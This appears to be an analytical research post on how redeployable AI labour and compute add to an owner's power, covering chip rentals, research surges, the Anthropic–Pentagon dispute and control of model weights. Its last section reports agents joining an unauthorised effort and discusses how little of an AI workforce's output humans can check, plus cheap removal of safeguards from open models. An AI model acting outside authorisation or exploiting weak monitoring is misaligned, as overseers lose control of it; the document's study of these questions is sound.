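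Companies can also rent chips from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI (now part of SpaceX) had been using, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. A company can therefore hand over an entire AI data centre to a competitor, which would be almost impossible with a workforce of similar value.

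Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and other chips. If all of that were for Colossus 1, the rate would be about $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent. The true rate must be lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. Chips are fungible in that many companies can use them, but hundreds of thousands are hard to get at once without paying extra. The contract also means xAI can't easily take Colossus 1 back if it suddenly needs more computing for its own models.

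Buying new chips is slower. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing a delivery took about three months. By the end of the year, it had cut this to weeks. If the usual delay is three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

For now, the leading developers can grow by outbidding other users. The five in the table probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

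In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a fifth of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than everyone else have about four-fifths of it within five years. After that, even the richest buyer would have to wait for factories to make more chips or move chips from its other work.

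## What redeployable AI labour adds to an actor's power

Baldwin treats power as getting others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Labour is one way to do this, and AI labour that moves easily between tasks is a flexible way. But its owner's power may not transfer as easily, because most of what an owner might want also depends on other resources and other people.

### Every copy on one problem

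Redeployable labour seems to add most to an actor's power when time is short. Suppose a government has a month to find the weak points in its electricity grid before an expected attack. If it relied on human staff, it would have to hire specialists or take them from other work, and the country may not have enough of them. It could instead move nearly all its AI copies to the grid for a month and then return them to their previous work.

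Epoch AI considers a surge of this kind into AI research. OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, which would make little difference across the whole economy because the world's workforce is more than a hundred times as large. But the leading AI laboratories together employ only about 10,000 people, and not all of them are researchers. A tenth of the digital workers would be 700,000, or 70 for every employee. In one month they would do work that would take 10,000 people nearly six years.

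Because the estimate of 7 million digital workers is uncertain, a tenth of them could be anywhere from 4 per employee, at the bottom of the interval, to 3,000 at the top. Both figures count only tasks that AI can do, and a month replaces six years only if the work splits into parts that can be done at the same time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 700,000 of them would have a much narrower range of ideas than 700,000 people.

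Even so, the owner gains a real advantage from being able to move all the copies into a field where few people work, although moving them doesn't make the workforce any larger. Adding 700,000 competent researchers to a speciality that has 10,000 could transform it, whereas the same number of extra shop assistants would hardly change retailing.

### A forecast of a million copies

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes how AI might automate its own development and far surpass people during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

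The supplement's table gives lower figures of 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens per second. A million copies at the headline speed of 500 words per second, or about 670 tokens, would produce 2.6 times as many tokens in total. Both versions assume that the company has designed its own chips for running models, and that better software has cut its average model from ten trillion weights to two trillion within the year.

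The chip forecast has held up well so far. Dean's figures give the leading company about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 1.74 million for OpenAI. AI models have improved more slowly than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts progress on measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, it estimates, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further.

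The number of AI researchers also seems to be well behind the scenario, which has 300,000 in early 2027. OpenAI reported that in August 2026 agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked. At that ratio, even a research organisation of 5,000 people would have had only about 5,200 agents at work at any moment.

### Copies against experiments

In Dean's scenario, the share of the company's compute for AI researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027, even once they are superintelligent, because a larger share would leave too few chips for their experiments. The share for experiments grows from 5% in 2025 to 35% in late 2027.

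AI research needs chips because much of it consists of training trial models to see what works. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the laboratories have enough researchers but too few chips for experiments. Because a chip that is running an AI researcher can't be used to test an idea, the article concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of its best people.

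A rough calculation suggests that this is too strong. The article quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times as much compute would make the work maybe five times faster. Since 10<sup>0.7</sup> is about 5, that corresponds to:

speed of research ∝ compute<sup>0.7</sup>

Inference Magazine also guesses that experiments take about 10% of a laboratory's compute. For OpenAI in October 2025, that would have been 110,000 H100-equivalents. The 700,000 digital workers would have needed a tenth of the chips that served users, or 48,000. Using those chips for experiments instead would have given OpenAI 44% more experimental compute and made research about 29% faster. The digital workers would therefore have had to speed up research by more than 29% to be a better use of the chips.

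That seems a fairly low threshold for 700,000 capable workers, who could also write code and catch faulty designs before an experiment starts. But the threshold rises with the size of the surge. If OpenAI had given experiments all 480,000 of the chips that served users, research would have gone about 3.2 times as fast, so an all-out surge of AI researchers would have had to speed it up by more than that. Both guesses are rough, and the one about Gemini concerned the whole programme, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

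Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in capability each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, the gains from research outpace its growing difficulty and progress speeds up. From past trends, they estimate that *r* is between 1 and 4. But researchers made that progress with ever more chips, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock, which leaves the question open.

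They also describe ways around the shortage. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

Training time is a harder limit on a surge at a decisive moment. If the first training run takes *T* months and each later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, then any number of runs will take less than:

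*T* / (1 − *k*)

If the first run takes two months, the limit is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and 8 months when *k* is 0.75. A one-month surge would end before the first new model was ready.

Inference Magazine expects a shortage of experiments to slow robotics, chip design and medicine too. An owner can move a million AI biologists onto one disease overnight, but the capacity of existing laboratories would limit their progress. Such a surge is most valuable for work that is nearly all reasoning and text, such as mathematics or finding software flaws.

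### Influence over whom?

When a surge succeeds, it gives the owner more research, software or money, but getting other people to do something takes a further step.

Saxena's *Lost in Conversion* applies Baldwin's ideas to China's arms industry. Chinese shipyards build container ships alongside destroyers, and in wartime they could quickly switch to repairing warships or building simple supply vessels. This surge capacity is much like that of AI labour, though no war has yet tested it. The influence China gets from its arms industry is narrower. Saxena finds it clearest in military matters and over the main buyers of Chinese weapons, such as Pakistan, Serbia, Thailand and Algeria. China's shipyards give it no obvious influence over Brazil in a dispute about soybeans, for example.

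AI labour will probably be just as uneven. Suppose a company wants a town council's permission to build a data centre. Its 700,000 digital workers could redesign the building and answer every objection in writing. But if the councillors are worried about the town's water, more documents may only annoy them. The councillors can read only so much, and adding digital workers wouldn't change that.

Some kinds of influence do depend on how much labour an actor has. A state that finds the flaws in an opponent's software first can threaten that opponent, and a company can sell AI labour and spend the money on lobbyists. But the state's threat works only on opponents who rely on that software, and it would be no use in a mayoral election.

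### When rivals have copies too

Being able to redirect copies gives an owner no advantage over a rival who can do the same. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put the same share of their chips on one problem at the end of 2025, with equally good models, OpenAI would have had 11 agents for every 10 of Google DeepMind's. The advantage comes from having more chips or a better model, and fungibility lets the owner apply it to more problems.

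A better model may not stay ahead for long. A November 2026 report by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China says federal investigations found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. It also cites an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs were arguing for restrictions and the comparison came from a competitor, but the US standards agency also rated Zhipu's model the most capable of its kind at cyber work. Its weights are public, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

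Chips are harder to copy than models. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing as China since 2022, but it is divided among competing companies. Dean expected China to pool its chips in a single national effort. Such an effort, with a tenth of the world's AI computing, would have had about as many chips at the end of 2025 as OpenAI alone.

Actors without chips, such as a small country or a trade union, are worse off because they can't answer a surge of AI labour with one of their own. Even an equal rival can respond only after noticing the surge, so an owner who moves first may have several weeks in which everyone else's copies are still assigned to other work.

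### What the developer and the law allow

An actor that rents AI labour can redirect it only as far as the contract permits. In 2026, such limits led to a court battle between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

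Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that one designation violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after making it (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought a contractor who enforces its restrictions openly isn't the kind of risk the law covers. In October, Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked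 the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute illustrates Baldwin's point that a strong bridge hand can be weak in poker. Anthropic had over a million chips and some of the world's best models, but they didn't help it get one customer to accept two restrictions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and stop using Claude, but it couldn't make the company drop its terms.

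The majority's concern about reliability is more serious when copies are interchangeable. If one soldier refuses an order, another may carry it out, but a refusal that a developer has trained into the weights affects every copy at once. Such limits are much weaker for an actor that holds the weights, because it can retrain the model. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model. An actor that has done this is constrained only by the law and the people involved.

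### Models that are hard to remove

Labour also becomes harder to replace once its users have built other systems around it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes a warning in the House report that if Chinese models became established in American companies, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the report's foreword gives those figures for equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. It gives a timescale of months for AI models.

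The evidence from companies supports the shorter estimate. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Most of the models were therefore about as easy to replace as the argument for fungibility implies, and the six-month delay would come from the larger system around that one model.

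A developer doesn't necessarily gain power over a company that depends on its model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and it neither has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer nor pays one. Alibaba can't stop those copies from running. It could withhold future models, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. The committees also worry that a developer's training choices will affect how the copies behave, wherever they run.

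### Who gives the orders

Publishing a model's weights lets thousands of owners direct their own copies. The House committees found some of the same Chinese model families at large American companies and in Chinese military procurement records. One July tender required DeepSeek's technology in a cyber training facility. Control of a closed model is usually divided. The developer holds the weights, another company may own the chips, and customers give the daily instructions. A surge requires the developer and the chip owner to agree, and customers lose their service.

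Redirecting AI labour requires the consent of far fewer people than redirecting a human workforce of the same size. An employer who wants 700,000 people to take on an objectionable project has to persuade most of them, and some will refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. A few engineers could redirect 700,000 copies of an AI system in an afternoon. This may be the largest addition to an owner's power, because it allows some projects that people would refuse to work on.

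But the copies may not do what the owner wants. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised effort. When agents redirect themselves, their flexibility doesn't add to their owner's power.

Human staff could check very little of what a large AI workforce did. At October 2025 volumes, 700,000 digital workers would produce about 1.9 trillion tokens a day. If all 10,000 employees of the leading laboratories spent eight hours a day reading, at 240,000 tokens each, they would read about one token in 800. Other models would have to check the rest, although they tend to miss the same things. In Dean's scenario, the company sets aside 3% to 4% of its compute in 2027 for monitoring, assuming that a cheaper model reads roughly half of all input and output text.
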